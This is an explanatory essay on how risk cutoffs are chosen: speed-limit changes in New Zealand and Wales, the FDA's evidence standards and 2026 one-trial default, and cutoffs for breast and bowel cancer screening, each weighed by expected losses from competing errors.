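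It could have used some existing evidence. In March 2024 the engineering firm WSP gave NZTA an assessment of earlier changes to limits, mostly from 2020 to 2023. Timothy Welch, a lecturer in urban planning at the University of Auckland and a critic of the reversal, describes its results in *Evidence shows higher speed limits don’t make financial sense*. He reports that nearly 27 fewer people a year died or were seriously injured on roads with lower limits, and that the savings in crash costs were generally 2 to 10 times the value of the time drivers lost. If the roads with restored limits resemble the ones WSP studied, raising their limits makes economic sense only if New Zealand values deaths and injuries at between a half and a tenth of its official figures.

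Some of the reductions in the WSP results look too large for lower limits alone to explain. Average speeds fell by 5 to 9 percent, for which the power model gives 19 to 31 percent fewer fatal crashes. On the highway from Blenheim to Nelson, deaths and serious injuries fell by 82 percent, compared with a predicted 22 percent. Authorities tend to lower limits on roads that have just had a few years with unusually many crashes, and crashes on such roads usually fall anyway. Covid lockdowns also reduced traffic. NZTA's *Safe system case study safe and appropriate speed limits on rural roads* gives a more believable figure. It compared three rural sites where the limit was lowered with similar roads where it stayed the same, and found reductions of around 30 percent or more.

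The Spinoff's *Simeon Brown deemed speed limit cuts ‘anti-car ideology’* reports Welch's own 2026 estimate for Auckland, which had lowered limits on 662 roads for 30 months. Welch compared that period with the 60 months before it, adjusting for traffic, weather, lockdowns and factors such as drunk driving. Crashes fell by 17 percent on local streets and 7 percent on busier roads. He concluded that the lower limits had probably prevented 138 crashes, 29 serious injuries and four deaths.

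Welch could not show that raising the limits again had done harm. Crashes afterwards were 5 to 7 percent above the old level, but the period was short and the increase was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate of four deaths is also uncertain. Welch told The Spinoff that the data made it "very clear" that higher speeds had killed people, a stronger claim than his figures support.

A crash on Te Irirangi Drive in March 2026 prompted his work. It killed a nine-year-old girl, a year after the limit there had gone back up from 60 to 80 kilometers per hour. The road had no fatal crashes in the 26 months with the lower limit, and one in the 60 months before. But a road that averages one fatal crash every five years has about a 65 percent chance of going any 26 months without one, and nobody can say whether the girl would have lived under the lower limit.

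Chris Bishop, the transport minister, replied that voters had backed the reversal, that 65 percent of consultation respondents supported it, and that alcohol and drugs are the leading factor in road deaths. Even if they are, a drunk driver's crash is more likely to kill someone at a higher speed.

### Wales makes 20 mph the default

On September 17, 2023, Wales lowered the default limit from 30 to 20 mph on streets with lighting, most of them residential or busy with pedestrians. *Welsh road casualties fall 35% on 20mph and 30mph roads* (Browning, 2026) reports that the length of road with a 20 mph limit rose from about 870 kilometers to 13,000. Between April to June 2023 and the same months of 2026, the number of collisions police recorded on 20 and 30 mph roads combined fell from 477 to 299, and the number of people killed or injured fell from 584 to 378.

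The Welsh Government's *Road collisions and casualties continue to fall* quotes Mark Hooper, the deputy transport minister, as saying that each of those figures represented someone who had avoided injury or death. The UK's statistics regulator, the Office for Statistics Regulation, is more careful. OSR (2026) recommends comparing the three years before the change with the three years after it, and the later period ended only in September 2026. It advises people to be skeptical of confident claims about cause. It also says that official data on how much traffic uses roads with each speed limit are lacking, so a fall in collisions could partly mean that people drove less on these streets.

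Fuel prices and safer cars affect all of Britain, so comparing Wales with England and Scotland helps separate out the effect of the 20 mph limit. Senedd Research's *What impact has 20mph had on road safety in Wales?* (2026), from the Welsh parliament's research service, used yearly averages to compare the second quarter of 2023 with the end of 2024. Collisions on 20 and 30 mph roads fell by 22.5 percent in Wales and 4.7 percent in England, a difference of about 18 percentage points, and rose by 1.5 percent in Scotland. Collisions on other Welsh roads hardly changed.

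An effect of that size is plausible. Brake's *Reduced speeds on 20mph roads in Wales a turning point* cites a Transport Research Laboratory rule of thumb that each 1 mph reduction in average speed cuts collisions on slow urban roads by 6 percent. If lowering the limit by 10 mph reduces average speed by 3 to 4 mph, a change of the size seen on the freeways van Benthem studied, collisions should fall by 17 to 22 percent under this rule.

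The limit probably can't explain all of the 37 percent fall in collisions since 2023. Between spring 2025 and spring 2026, collisions on 20 and 30 mph roads fell 22 percent, though the default limit hadn't changed. Drivers were also obeying it less, as Clark reported in *Declining compliance with 20mph limits in Wales* (2026). Collisions on all Welsh roads fell 19 percent in the same year, so something else must have been making roads safer or emptier.

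Too few people die on these roads to show whether the 20 mph limit reduced deaths. Between 24 and 35 people a year died on them from 2015 to 2018, according to StatsWales' *Police recorded road casualties with adjusted severities, by speed limit*. With an average of 29, chance alone can produce anything from about 19 to 40, so one year's count could easily hide a fall of a fifth. The rise in deaths on all Welsh roads from 84 in 2024 to 91 in 2025 is also well within chance, and those totals include motorways and country roads where the limit did not change. Politicians from Reform UK nevertheless blamed the 20 mph limit for the rise, as Price describes in *Reform UK accused of twisting 20mph road death figures* (2026).

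The independent evaluation has yet to produce an estimate of lives or injuries saved. According to the Welsh Government's *Request for information* (2026), a first report on how the policy was carried out was due in spring 2026, interim results in spring 2027 and the final analysis in 2029. The evaluators were to begin checking in October 2026 whether any outside traffic data were good enough to use. The Welsh parliament has already voted on a Reform motion to scrap the limits, rejecting it by 51 votes to 37, Groves reported in *Senedd rejects Reform bid to scrap 20mph speed limits* (2026).

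### Who gains the time and who bears the risk

A higher limit saves drivers and their passengers time, but usually not much. Driving at 70 mph instead of 65 saves at most 6.6 minutes over 100 miles. In a town, driving at 30 mph instead of 20 saves at most a minute per mile, and less with junctions and queues. On the Auckland roads where limits changed, journeys took 8 percent longer, according to Auckland Transport's *Safe speeds phase 1 2 3 interim evaluation period ending December 2023*. That adds less than a minute to a ten-minute drive, but across a whole city it adds up to many hours.

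Crashes also delay drivers. *What the data shows crash delays really cost Auckland* (Welch, 2025) estimates that crashes caused nearly NZ$200 million of delay and other disruption in Auckland over three years. That is only about 2 percent of the paper's total for the cost of crashes, so it makes little difference to whether a lower limit is worthwhile.

On a freeway, most of the people a higher speed limit puts at risk are in cars, and most of them save time. The exceptions are people who prefer to drive slowly and people who live beside the road. In a town, pedestrians save no time when cars go faster, and they have no seat belt or airbag.

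People in cars may still account for most of the injuries that a lower limit prevents, because there are so many of them. Nation.Cymru's *Biggest fall in road casualties among drivers and passengers* (2026) reports that about 400 fewer drivers and passengers were killed or injured on Wales's 20 and 30 mph roads in 2024–25 than in 2022–23, the largest fall for any group. If the limit caused much of that fall, many of the people it protects are the drivers it slows down.

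The Welsh evidence on people outside cars is weaker. road.cc's *Serious cyclist injuries down 50% and overall road casualties continue to fall* (2026) reports that serious injuries to cyclists have halved, but in 2023 one of the four Welsh police forces changed how it classifies injuries, so counts of serious injuries are hard to compare. Transport for Wales' *Default 20mph speed limit on restricted roads* (2025) concluded that it was too early to meaningfully assess collisions involving pedestrians and cyclists. It also found no clear sign that drivers had become more willing to give way to people crossing.

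New Zealand's 2024 rule requires lower speed limits at the school gate when children arrive and leave, in place of permanent reductions across the surrounding streets. The government argues that this targets the danger, and it avoids slowing drivers at night. But a child who walks a kilometer to school spends most of the trip on streets with the ordinary limit. Most adults drive on some days and walk on others, so they save some time in return for the added risk. Children, and people too frail or too poor to drive, save much less.

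## How much evidence should a drug need before sale?

To sell a new drug in the United States, a company must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. In each clinical trial, the FDA usually accepts a 2.5 percent chance that a useless drug will pass by luck. For decades it generally expected two successful trials, but in 2026 it made one trial the default, as long as other evidence supports the result. People will die from taking harmful or useless drugs if the FDA asks for too little evidence, and from waiting for drugs that work if it asks for too much.

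### False approval and false rejection

In the simplest kind of trial, researchers randomly assign patients either the drug or a placebo, then compare the two groups. Luck can make a useless drug look good (a false approval) or hide the effect of a good one (a false rejection). The regulator limits false approvals by choosing a significance level. At 2.5 percent, one useless drug in 40 will pass. The chance of a false rejection then depends on how well the drug works and how many patients take part.

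Suppose a trial has 1,000 patients in each group, and a working drug improves the average result by an eighth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much patients differ from one another. If the cutoff lets 2.5 percent of useless drugs pass, the trial will miss a working drug about 20 percent of the time. Loosening the cutoff to 20 percent reduces the misses to about 2.5 percent, but then one useless drug in five will pass. Doubling the number of patients instead reduces the misses to about 2 percent without letting more useless drugs pass, but a bigger trial takes longer, and people outside it have to wait for the result.

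A regulator can compare cutoffs by calculating the expected loss from each:

expected loss = (chance the drug is useless × false-approval rate × harm) + (chance it works × false-rejection rate × benefit lost)

In a hypothetical example, a deadly disease has 10,000 patients, and a drug for it has an even chance of working. If the drug works, it will prevent 3,000 deaths. If it is useless, its side effects will kill 100 people. With the 2.5 percent cutoff, the expected loss is about 1 death from false approval and 300 from false rejection. With the 20 percent cutoff, it is 10 deaths from false approval and about 38 from false rejection, so the looser cutoff results in far fewer expected deaths.

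For a mild disease, a working drug might prevent only 10 deaths. If the other numbers stay the same, the stricter cutoff has an expected loss of about 2 deaths and the looser one about 10.

The better cutoff also depends on how likely the drug is to work. If a working drug would prevent 500 deaths and has an even chance of working, the looser cutoff is better (16 expected deaths against 51). If only one such candidate in ten works, the stricter cutoff is better (12 expected deaths against 19).

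### The best cutoff for each disease

In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) made this kind of calculation for 25 of the leading causes of death in the United States. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) published a version under the same title in the *Journal of Econometrics*, but the figures here are from the 2015 version.

They scored the severity of each disease from 0 to 1. The score is the number of deaths from the disease in a year plus the years people live with disability from it, divided by the number of people who have it or died of it. They set the harm from a useless drug at 0.07 per patient for every disease, using national data on the adverse effects of medical treatment. They assumed that each drug is equally likely to have the effect described above, an eighth of a standard deviation, or to do nothing but cause side effects. They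 also counted losses during the trial, both to patients who take a useless drug and to everyone who waits for a good one. Then they looked for the trial size and cutoff with the lowest expected loss.

| Disease | Severity | Patients per group | Best false-approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 1,373 | 14.6% |
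| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 1,633 | 8.1% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2,087 | 2.8% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

The best cutoff was looser than 2.5 percent for 20 of the 25 diseases and stricter for five. Prostate cancer counts as mild, with a best cutoff of 1.2 percent, because most men who have it live with it for years. But a man whose cancer has spread would want a much looser cutoff.

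The results for the deadliest diseases depend on a generous assumption, because Montazerhodjat and Lo count the entire burden of the disease as the harm from rejecting a working drug, as if the drug would have cured patients. Yet they assume the drug has only a small effect, and many real cancer drugs add only weeks or months of life. If a working drug for pancreatic cancer removed a tenth of the burden, their formula would give a best cutoff of about 4 percent instead of 27.9 percent. They also assume that an ineffective drug has side effects. It may have none, which would raise the best cutoff.

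They also assume that the cutoff doesn't affect which drugs companies test, but *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) discusses why it might. If a trial costs $100 million and approval would bring in $1 billion, a company can profit on average from testing a useless drug whenever its chance of passing is above 10 percent. With a cutoff of 27.9 percent, companies would have reason to submit almost anything, and the chance that a typical candidate works would fall well below 50 percent. The paper recommends a false-approval rate of roughly the trial's cost divided by four times the revenue, or 2.5 percent in this example. That leaves some room for looser cutoffs in rare diseases, where revenue may be lower, though high prices can make up for having few patients.

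### Delay against disaster

American law did not require proof that drugs work until 1962. Congress acted after thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women in Europe and elsewhere took for morning sickness, caused severe malformations in about 10,000 babies. Few of these babies were born in the United States because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had held up the drug's application over its weak safety data. Although the problem with thalidomide was safety, the new law also required "substantial evidence" of effectiveness.

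The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that this requirement had harmed patients more than it helped them. The number of new drugs reaching the American market each year had fallen by more than half, and he found little sign that most of the missing drugs would have been useless. He reasoned that doctors would have stopped prescribing useless drugs after trying them, but sales of drugs launched before 1962 had held up about as well as sales of later ones.

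The fall in new drugs might have had another cause, such as a shortage of easy discoveries. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas tested this in 1978 by comparing the United States with Britain. Companies got fewer new drugs for their research money in both countries, but the decline was steeper in the United States, so regulation probably explains part of the American decline. Peltzman's claim about quality has held up less well. The FDA had experts review the drugs it had approved before 1962, and eventually judged about three in ten products ineffective. Doctors had kept prescribing them, perhaps because many patients get better anyway.

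Critics in the 1970s also complained of a "drug lag", the extra time Americans waited for medicines already on sale abroad. The delay hurt patients who needed those medicines, but it sometimes protected people from harmful ones. Practolol, a heart drug, went on sale in Britain in 1970 and never reached the American market. It damaged some patients' eyes and scarred their abdomens, and its maker withdrew it from general use within about six years.

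In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, in return for deadlines. Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and two co-authors estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs reviewed under the new system and later withdrawn for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most 56,000 years. This supports Peltzman's view that delay does harm, but only for delay in the review. Faster reviewers can read the same evidence sooner, but Peltzman objected to how much evidence companies had to produce. The gains are dollar estimates converted into years of life, not counts of patients who survived.

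Even a large set of trials can miss a drug's harms, as happened with Vioxx. Merck withdrew the painkiller in 2004, five years after it went on sale, when a trial showed that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. A stricter cutoff for effectiveness would not have kept it off the market, because it did relieve pain. Detecting a rare harm takes more patients and more time. If 3,000 people take a drug and none die of it, the true risk of death could still be as high as one in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 deaths among a million users.

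Since 1992 the FDA has also offered accelerated approval, which BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* describes as early access followed by a confirmatory trial. Companies can qualify by showing an effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumor size that may predict whether patients live longer or feel better, but the prediction can be wrong. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a weekly injection to prevent premature birth, largely on the strength of a single trial. A later trial with about 1,700 women found that it neither prevented premature births nor made babies healthier. The drug probably had no effect, but doctors prescribed it for 12 years, until the FDA withdrew approval in 2023.

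Regulators also often rely on surrogate evidence outside the accelerated approval program. According to RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, most approvals of adult cancer drugs over two decades were regular approvals that extended a drug to new uses on surrogate evidence. A company with a regular approval usually has no duty to run the kind of follow-up trial that found no benefit from Makena.

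### Whose deaths get noticed

Doctors could identify thalidomide's victims because the malformations it caused are otherwise very rare. When a good drug arrives late, the resulting deaths are statistical, because nobody can tell which of the patients who died waiting would have been saved. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), published by the free-market think tank FEE, places these patients in an "invisible graveyard". Newspapers report on people killed by a drug the FDA approved, so officials have reason to fear approving a bad drug more than delaying a good one. The Mercatus Center, a research center with similar politics, also blames the FDA's caution on fear of criticism when approved products fail.

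This fear can change which cutoff an official prefers. In the example above where a working drug would prevent 500 deaths and has an even chance of working, the stricter cutoff leads to three times as many expected deaths as the looser one. But an official might give deaths from false rejection a tenth of the weight of deaths from false approval, because the public will never hear about them. The stricter cutoff then looks better, with a weighted loss of about 6, compared with 11 for the looser one.

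The contrast between the two groups of victims is sometimes weaker. Heart attacks are common, so hardly anyone who had one while taking Vioxx could know whether the drug had caused it. Patients waiting for a drug can also campaign for it. AIDS activists in the late 1980s pressed the FDA to release experimental treatments sooner, which helped bring about accelerated approval. Marty Makary resigned as head of the FDA in May 2026 after criticism that included disputes over rare-disease therapies the agency had rejected, according to Drug Topics' *Makary Resigns as FDA Commissioner After 13 Months Via Screenshot* (2026). Future patients can't campaign in this way because they don't yet know that they will get the disease.

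### From two trials to one

In February 2026 Makary and Vinay Prasad, then head of the FDA's center for vaccines and other biological products, announced that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would be the new default. Congress had allowed this since 1997, and it was already common. Kaplan (2026) found in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* that from 2017 to 2024 new drugs were most often approved on the basis of one study. Cancer and rare-disease drugs often needed only one trial before the change, so AJMC expects it to matter most for common diseases.

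Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, acknowledge that a second trial cuts the chance of approving an inert drug from 250 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000. Requiring both trials to succeed also raises the chance of rejecting a drug that works. If each trial has a 90 percent chance of detecting such a drug, both will succeed only 81 percent of the time. One trial of twice the size, with a cutoff as strict as the two combined, would detect it about 91 percent of the time. A second trial, however, repeats the test with different doctors and patients, which may expose a mistake in the first.

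Prasad and Makary argue that scientists now understand much better how drugs work, so laboratory findings, studies of related drugs and patient records can provide much of the confirmation that a second trial would. A trial can cost $30 million to $150 million and take years. They also point out that two trials with the same flaw, such as comparing a drug with an outdated treatment, can both mislead. They promise to examine the single trial more closely. The FDA may still require a second trial when a drug's mechanism is unclear or the first trial measured only a surrogate outcome.

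Prasad and Makary are right that repeating a bad design doesn't fix it. But a convincing account of how a drug works is weaker evidence than they imply, since companies seldom pay for a large trial without one and many of those trials still fail. They also expect a "surge in drug development", and some of the extra candidates may be poor. If approval required one trial costing $30 million, a company could profit on average from testing a useless drug if approval were worth more than $1.2 billion. If it required two such trials, approval would have to be worth nearly $50 billion. The requirement for confirmatory evidence makes this gamble less attractive, provided reviewers enforce it strictly.

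In June 2026 the FDA put the policy into a revised draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). The 2019 draft had described some large trials as equivalent to two, but the new one drops this and says any single trial also needs confirmatory evidence. According to a law firm's analysis, Latham & Watkins' *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), a company will generally need either a "highly persuasive" trial or "strong" confirmatory evidence. The company must also have tested the drug on enough people, for long enough, to judge its safety, which may require another trial.

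The draft also allows the FDA to accept a cutoff looser than 2.5 percent when a disease is severe, rare or poorly treated, if the company justifies the cutoff and gets the agency's agreement beforehand. As in the expected-loss formula, the FDA's reason is that some extra doubt about whether a drug works can be worth accepting to reduce the risk of rejecting or delaying a good one. A separate January draft goes further for Bayesian trials, in which researchers start with an estimate of how likely a drug is to work and update it as results come in. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) notes that the FDA may agree to some of these designs without tying them to a fixed false-approval rate.

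The June document was still a draft in early December 2026 and will not bind the FDA or companies even when final. Makary's successor, acting commissioner Kyle Diamantas, promised in July to return to conventional ways of announcing policy, according to BioCentury's *FDA uses informal channel to disavow Makary’s informal policy pronouncements* (2026). The one-trial default had already gone through a conventional channel by then.

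European regulators remain more cautious. Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* reports that the European Medicines Agency has accepted single trials since 2001, but only when the results are "exceptionally compelling" and much stronger than the usual significance level requires. In September 2026, the agency's leaders argued against making one trial a "rigid, default position".

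## How are cancer screening cutoffs chosen?

A screening program needs an age to start, an age to stop and an interval between tests. If the test gives a number, as the stool test for bowel cancer does, the program also needs a reading above which people go to hospital for more checks. Official advice in the United States is that women have a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, every two years from age 40 to 74. England invites women for one every three years from 50 to 70. Under either rule, some women die of cancers that more screening would have caught in time, and screening harms some healthy women.

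### What happens to 1,000 women

Suppose 1,000 women in Sweden have a mammogram and two radiologists read each one. The radiologists call 20 women back for more tests, which show that five have cancer and 15 don't. Over the next two years, about two of the other women (1.8 on average) learn they have breast cancer. These counts follow from the rates for women who had ordinary screening in a large trial, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

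Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease who test positive, here 5 of 6.8, or about 74 percent. Specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative, here 978 of 993, or 98.5 percent. The 15 healthy women called back had false positives. The 1.8 "missed" cancers include some that the radiologists overlooked and some that appeared only after the mammogram.

If radiologists called back more women, they would miss fewer cancers but cause more false alarms. Drug regulators face the same choice between two errors, and the same expected-loss formula applies here.

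Screening also causes harm through overdiagnosis, the discovery of a cancer that would never have made the person ill, either because the tumor hardly grows or because the person dies of something else first. The best trials suggest that 11 to 19 percent of the breast cancers diagnosed in them were overdiagnosed, according to the US Preventive Services Task Force's *Screening for Breast Cancer* (2024). In the Swedish example, that is about one woman in the 1,000. Because doctors can't tell that her cancer is harmless, she may have surgery and radiotherapy that cannot help her, and she may well believe that screening saved her life.

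Screening probably saved fewer than one of the five women whose cancers it found. According to the University of Oxford's *AgeX* (2025), a British expert panel concluded in 2012 that each invitation to screening prevents about 6 deaths per 10,000 women, or 0.6 per 1,000. The other women would have survived with later treatment, will die of the cancer anyway, or never needed treatment.

### The American ages and interval

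The Task Force is a panel of medical experts that advises on preventive care. Until 2024 it recommended mammograms every two years from 50 and left women in their forties to decide for themselves. To compare possible rules, it commissioned Trentham-Dietz, Chapman and colleagues (2024), whose *Collaborative Modeling to Compare Different Breast Cancer Screening Strategies* used six computer models to test 36 of them. The Task Force published these medians per 1,000 women over a lifetime of screening every two years, compared with no screening:

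| Women and ages | Mammograms | Deaths averted | Years of life gained | False alarms | Overdiagnosed cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All women, 40 to 74 | 16,116 | 8.2 | 165 | 1,376 | 14 |
| All women, 50 to 74 | 11,208 | 6.7 | 121 | 873 | 12 |
| Black women, 40 to 74 | 15,801 | 10.7 | 229 | 1,253 | 18 |
| Black women, 50 to 74 | 10,905 | 9.2 | 177 | 814 | 16 |

There are more false alarms than women in some rows because a woman can have several.

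Starting screening at 40 instead of 50 prevents 1.3 more deaths per 1,000 women. (The Task Force took the difference within each model before finding the median, so the figure isn't exactly 8.2 minus 6.7.) It also leads to about 4,900 more mammograms, 500 more false alarms and two more overdiagnosed cancers per 1,000 women. For every million women who follow the advice, starting at 50 would mean about 1,300 more deaths than starting at 40.

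The trials that compared mammograms with no screening began decades ago. For women aged 39 to 49, their pooled result is a 12 percent fall in breast cancer deaths, with a confidence interval from a 27 percent fall to no change. No new trial prompted the change in the recommendation, but breast cancer had become more common among women in their forties, by about 2 percent a year from 2015 to 2019. The Task Force also considered Black women separately, because they are about 40 percent more likely than white women to die of the disease. In the models, starting at 40 averts 1.8 more deaths per 1,000 Black women.

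The Task Force trusted the models less about when to stop screening. In the models, continuing to 79 averted another 0.8 deaths per 1,000 women, and the technical report, *Breast Cancer Screening With Mammography* (2024), found that stopping at 79 gave more benefit per mammogram than most rules that stopped at 74. But no trial had enrolled women of 75 or older. A study of more than a million Medicare patients, designed to imitate a trial, found that yearly screening from 75 to 84 raised the share diagnosed with breast cancer over eight years from 3.9 to 5.8 percent without reducing deaths from it. Many of the women diagnosed probably died of something else before the cancer could harm them. The Task Force therefore made no recommendation for or against screening after 74.

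Yearly mammograms would cause about 50 percent more false alarms and overdiagnosed cancers than mammograms every two years. Over ten years, half of women screened yearly with 3D mammograms have at least one false alarm, compared with 36 percent of those screened every two years. The Task Force found no trial or observational evidence that yearly screening saves more lives.

A large part of the harm in the table comes from false alarms that depend less on age or interval than on how readily radiologists call women back, a cutoff that the Task Force doesn't set. The Task Force's figures imply a false alarm in 8.5 percent of mammograms, while the Swedish rate was 1.5 percent. At the Swedish rate, the 4,900 extra mammograms from starting at 40 would cause about 74 false alarms instead of 500. However, American radiologists would probably miss some cancers if they were that selective, and younger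 women's denser breasts are harder to read.

### England's narrower rule

The 2012 panel estimated that England's seven invitations between 50 and 70 prevent about 4.3 deaths per 1,000 women. The American figure for ages 50 to 74 is 6.7, but it assumes every woman attends. NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10 year high* (2026) reports that 70.6 percent of those invited attended in 2024/25. Dividing 4.3 by that share gives roughly 6, so most of the gap may come from attendance rather than England's longer interval between screenings.

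The two countries can choose different rules based on the same trials, partly because the UK's screening committee considers cost and the Task Force does not. The committee measures health gains in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which give less weight to a year in poor health, and compares their monetary value with the program's cost. The National Health Service (NHS) must also find staff and machines for everyone it invites.

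The countries also differ in how much they rely on models. English researchers set up a trial called AgeX to test a wider age range before the NHS adopted one. Between 2009 and 2020 they randomly assigned 4.5 million women to receive either one extra screening invitation, at age 47 to 49 or 71 to 73, or none. The first results on deaths are due in 2027–28 and the final ones in 2032–33.

The researchers expect small effects. The University of Oxford estimates that extra invitations could plausibly prevent 0.2 deaths per 1,000 women invited in their late forties and 0.6 per 1,000 in their early seventies, or one death per 5,000 and about 1,700 invitations respectively. If so, a country that wanted to prevent the most deaths with one more mammogram per woman would offer it at the older age. The difference between the ages would be smaller if the country counted years of life saved, since younger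 women have more years to lose.

In an older British trial, researchers invited women to yearly mammograms from about age 40 to 48 and compared them with women who waited for the usual program at 50. Early screening reduced breast cancer deaths by 25 percent in the first ten years, or about one death prevented for every 1,150 women screened, according to the medical news site MDedge. That is close to the American models' 1.3 per 1,000, although the British women had a mammogram every year.

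Some research also supports England's three-year interval, though not its starting age. In a reply to critics of their comparison of 920 possible rules for the Netherlands, Kregting and Sankatsing argue that the Dutch program could do better without any more mammograms by screening every three years from age 44. *Trade-Offs Between Harms and Benefits of Different Breast Cancer Screening Intervals* reaches a similar conclusion about the interval for American women aged 50 to 74 who are at low or average risk and don't have dense breasts.

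### A cutoff limited by colonoscopies

England's bowel cancer screening program posts a stool test kit every two years to everyone aged 50 to 74. A laboratory measures the blood in the sample, and people with a high reading are offered a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and can remove polyps that might turn into cancer. For years the cutoff was 120 micrograms of blood protein per gram of stool. In January 2026, NHS England's *NHS to detect and prevent thousands more bowel cancers* (2026) announced that the cutoff would fall to 80 across the whole country by March 2028.

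The official advice had been much stricter. The UK National Screening Committee recommended a cutoff of 20, and ministers agreed, according to Whyte and Sun (2025), in *Model Health and Resource Consequences of Reducing the Faecal Immunochemical Test (FIT)*. The health department had commissioned their report to find out what each step toward 20 would require. They predicted these yearly results for England:

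| Cutoff | Follow-up procedures | Bleeds and perforations | Cancers found | Cancers missed that a cutoff of 20 would find | Bowel cancer deaths in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 132,955 | 133 | 6,292 | 5,796 | 15,663 |
| 100 | 153,106 | 154 | 6,624 | 5,464 | 15,275 |
| 80 | 180,945 | 182 | 6,955 | 5,133 | 14,796 |
| 60 | 223,318 | 224 | 7,286 | 4,802 | 14,177 |
| 40 | 301,629 | 303 | 10,763 | 1,325 | 13,320 |
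| 20 | 510,382 | 511 | 12,088 | 0 | 11,956 |

The last column describes a program that has run for about 25 years. At that point, lowering the cutoff from 120 to 80 would prevent 867 deaths a year, but 2,840 more people would die each year at 80 than at the recommended cutoff of 20. NHS England's announcement compared 80 with 120 and didn't mention the comparison with 20.

Hospitals don't have the staff for a cutoff of 20, which would require nearly four times as many procedures as a cutoff of 120. The UK National Screening Committee's *More sensitive bowel cancer screening test implemented* (2026) explains that even the move to 80 is gradual so that centers can recruit. Money seems to be a smaller obstacle, since Whyte and Sun estimate that a cutoff of 20 would eventually save £147 million a year in cancer treatment, or about £390 for each extra procedure.

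Colonoscopy capacity has constrained the program before. Bowel Cancer UK, a charity, describes an earlier review that found there were only enough colonoscopies to screen people aged 51 to 65 at a cutoff of 161. A service with a fixed number of colonoscopies has to choose between inviting more age groups and using a lower cutoff.

People referred from screening also compete for colonoscopies with patients who already have symptoms. English doctors refer patients with symptoms at a reading of just 10, because they are more likely to have cancer. In the long run, Whyte and Sun expect about 4 percent of follow-up colonoscopies from screening to find cancer at a cutoff of 120, and only 1.2 percent at 20. If a hospital made room for the extra screening patients by delaying people with symptoms, a lower cutoff could cause deaths. Whyte and Sun suggest comparing how often colonoscopies find cancer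 in each group before deciding who should get the extra appointments.

The estimates of missed cancers are shaky because they depend on a 2014 pilot study that followed up people with readings as low as 20 and found only 73 cancers. The jump of almost 3,500 cancers between two rows of the table comes from just 21 of those patients, who had readings between 40 and 60. Primary Care Notebook's *NHS Bowel Cancer Screening Programme* gives the test's sensitivity at a cutoff of 120 as 47.8 percent. Scaling that by the pilot's counts gives about 92 percent at 20 and 53 percent at 80, so the new cutoff of 80 will still miss almost half of bowel cancers.

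The program could also find more cancers without changing the cutoff if more people attended follow-up. In 2023, nearly a quarter of people with a reading above 120, about 21,000, did not attend a follow-up procedure. If they had cancer half as often as the people who attended, that would be more than 800 cancers, compared with the 663 that the lower cutoff should add each year at first. Some of the people who did not attend may have been too ill for a colonoscopy or had one privately.

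While the change spreads across England, the outcome of a test depends on where a person lives. United Lincolnshire Hospitals' *Changes to bowel cancer screening home-testing to start in April 2026* (2026) places Lincolnshire in the first wave. Someone there with a reading of 100 now qualifies for a colonoscopy, but someone with the same reading in an area that has not yet made the change does not. Scotland has used a cutoff of 80 from the start.

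### Screening by risk instead of age

Age is a crude guide to who will get breast cancer. A program could use genes, family history and breast density to screen women at high risk more often and others less. *Five-Year Absolute Risk–Based and Age-Based Breast Cancer Screening in the US* used models to compare such rules with mammograms every two years from age 40 to 74. Nine of the risk-based rules averted at least as many deaths, with 8 to 23 percent fewer false alarms.

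*Risk-Based vs Annual Breast Cancer Screening* reports the WISDOM trial, in which Esserman, Fiscalini and colleagues assigned half of 28,372 American women aged 40 to 74 to yearly mammograms and half to a schedule based on risk. In the risk-based group, the 2 percent at highest risk were to have a mammogram or an MRI scan every six months. The 27 percent at lowest risk, all in their forties, were to have no screening until they turned 50 or their risk rose.

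Over about five years, doctors found 21 advanced cancers (stage IIB or higher) in the risk-based group and 31 in the yearly group. The researchers had decided beforehand to call the risk-based approach safe if it led to fewer than 50 extra advanced cancers per 100,000 women a year. That was a lenient test, because the yearly group's rate turned out to be 48, so the limit allowed for a doubling. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 40 fewer advanced cancers to 4 more, far below the limit. The researchers had also hoped that the risk-based group would have fewer biopsies, but it did not.

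The larger problem is that women told to have fewer mammograms often had them anyway, and those assigned to yearly mammograms often skipped them. On average, women in the risk-based group had a recorded mammogram about every 28 months and those in the yearly group about every 26. The trial therefore provides little evidence about what would happen if low-risk women actually waited until 50. It also had too few advanced cancers and too short a follow-up to measure deaths. A similar European trial, MyPeBS, is due to report in 2027.

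### Reading mammograms with AI

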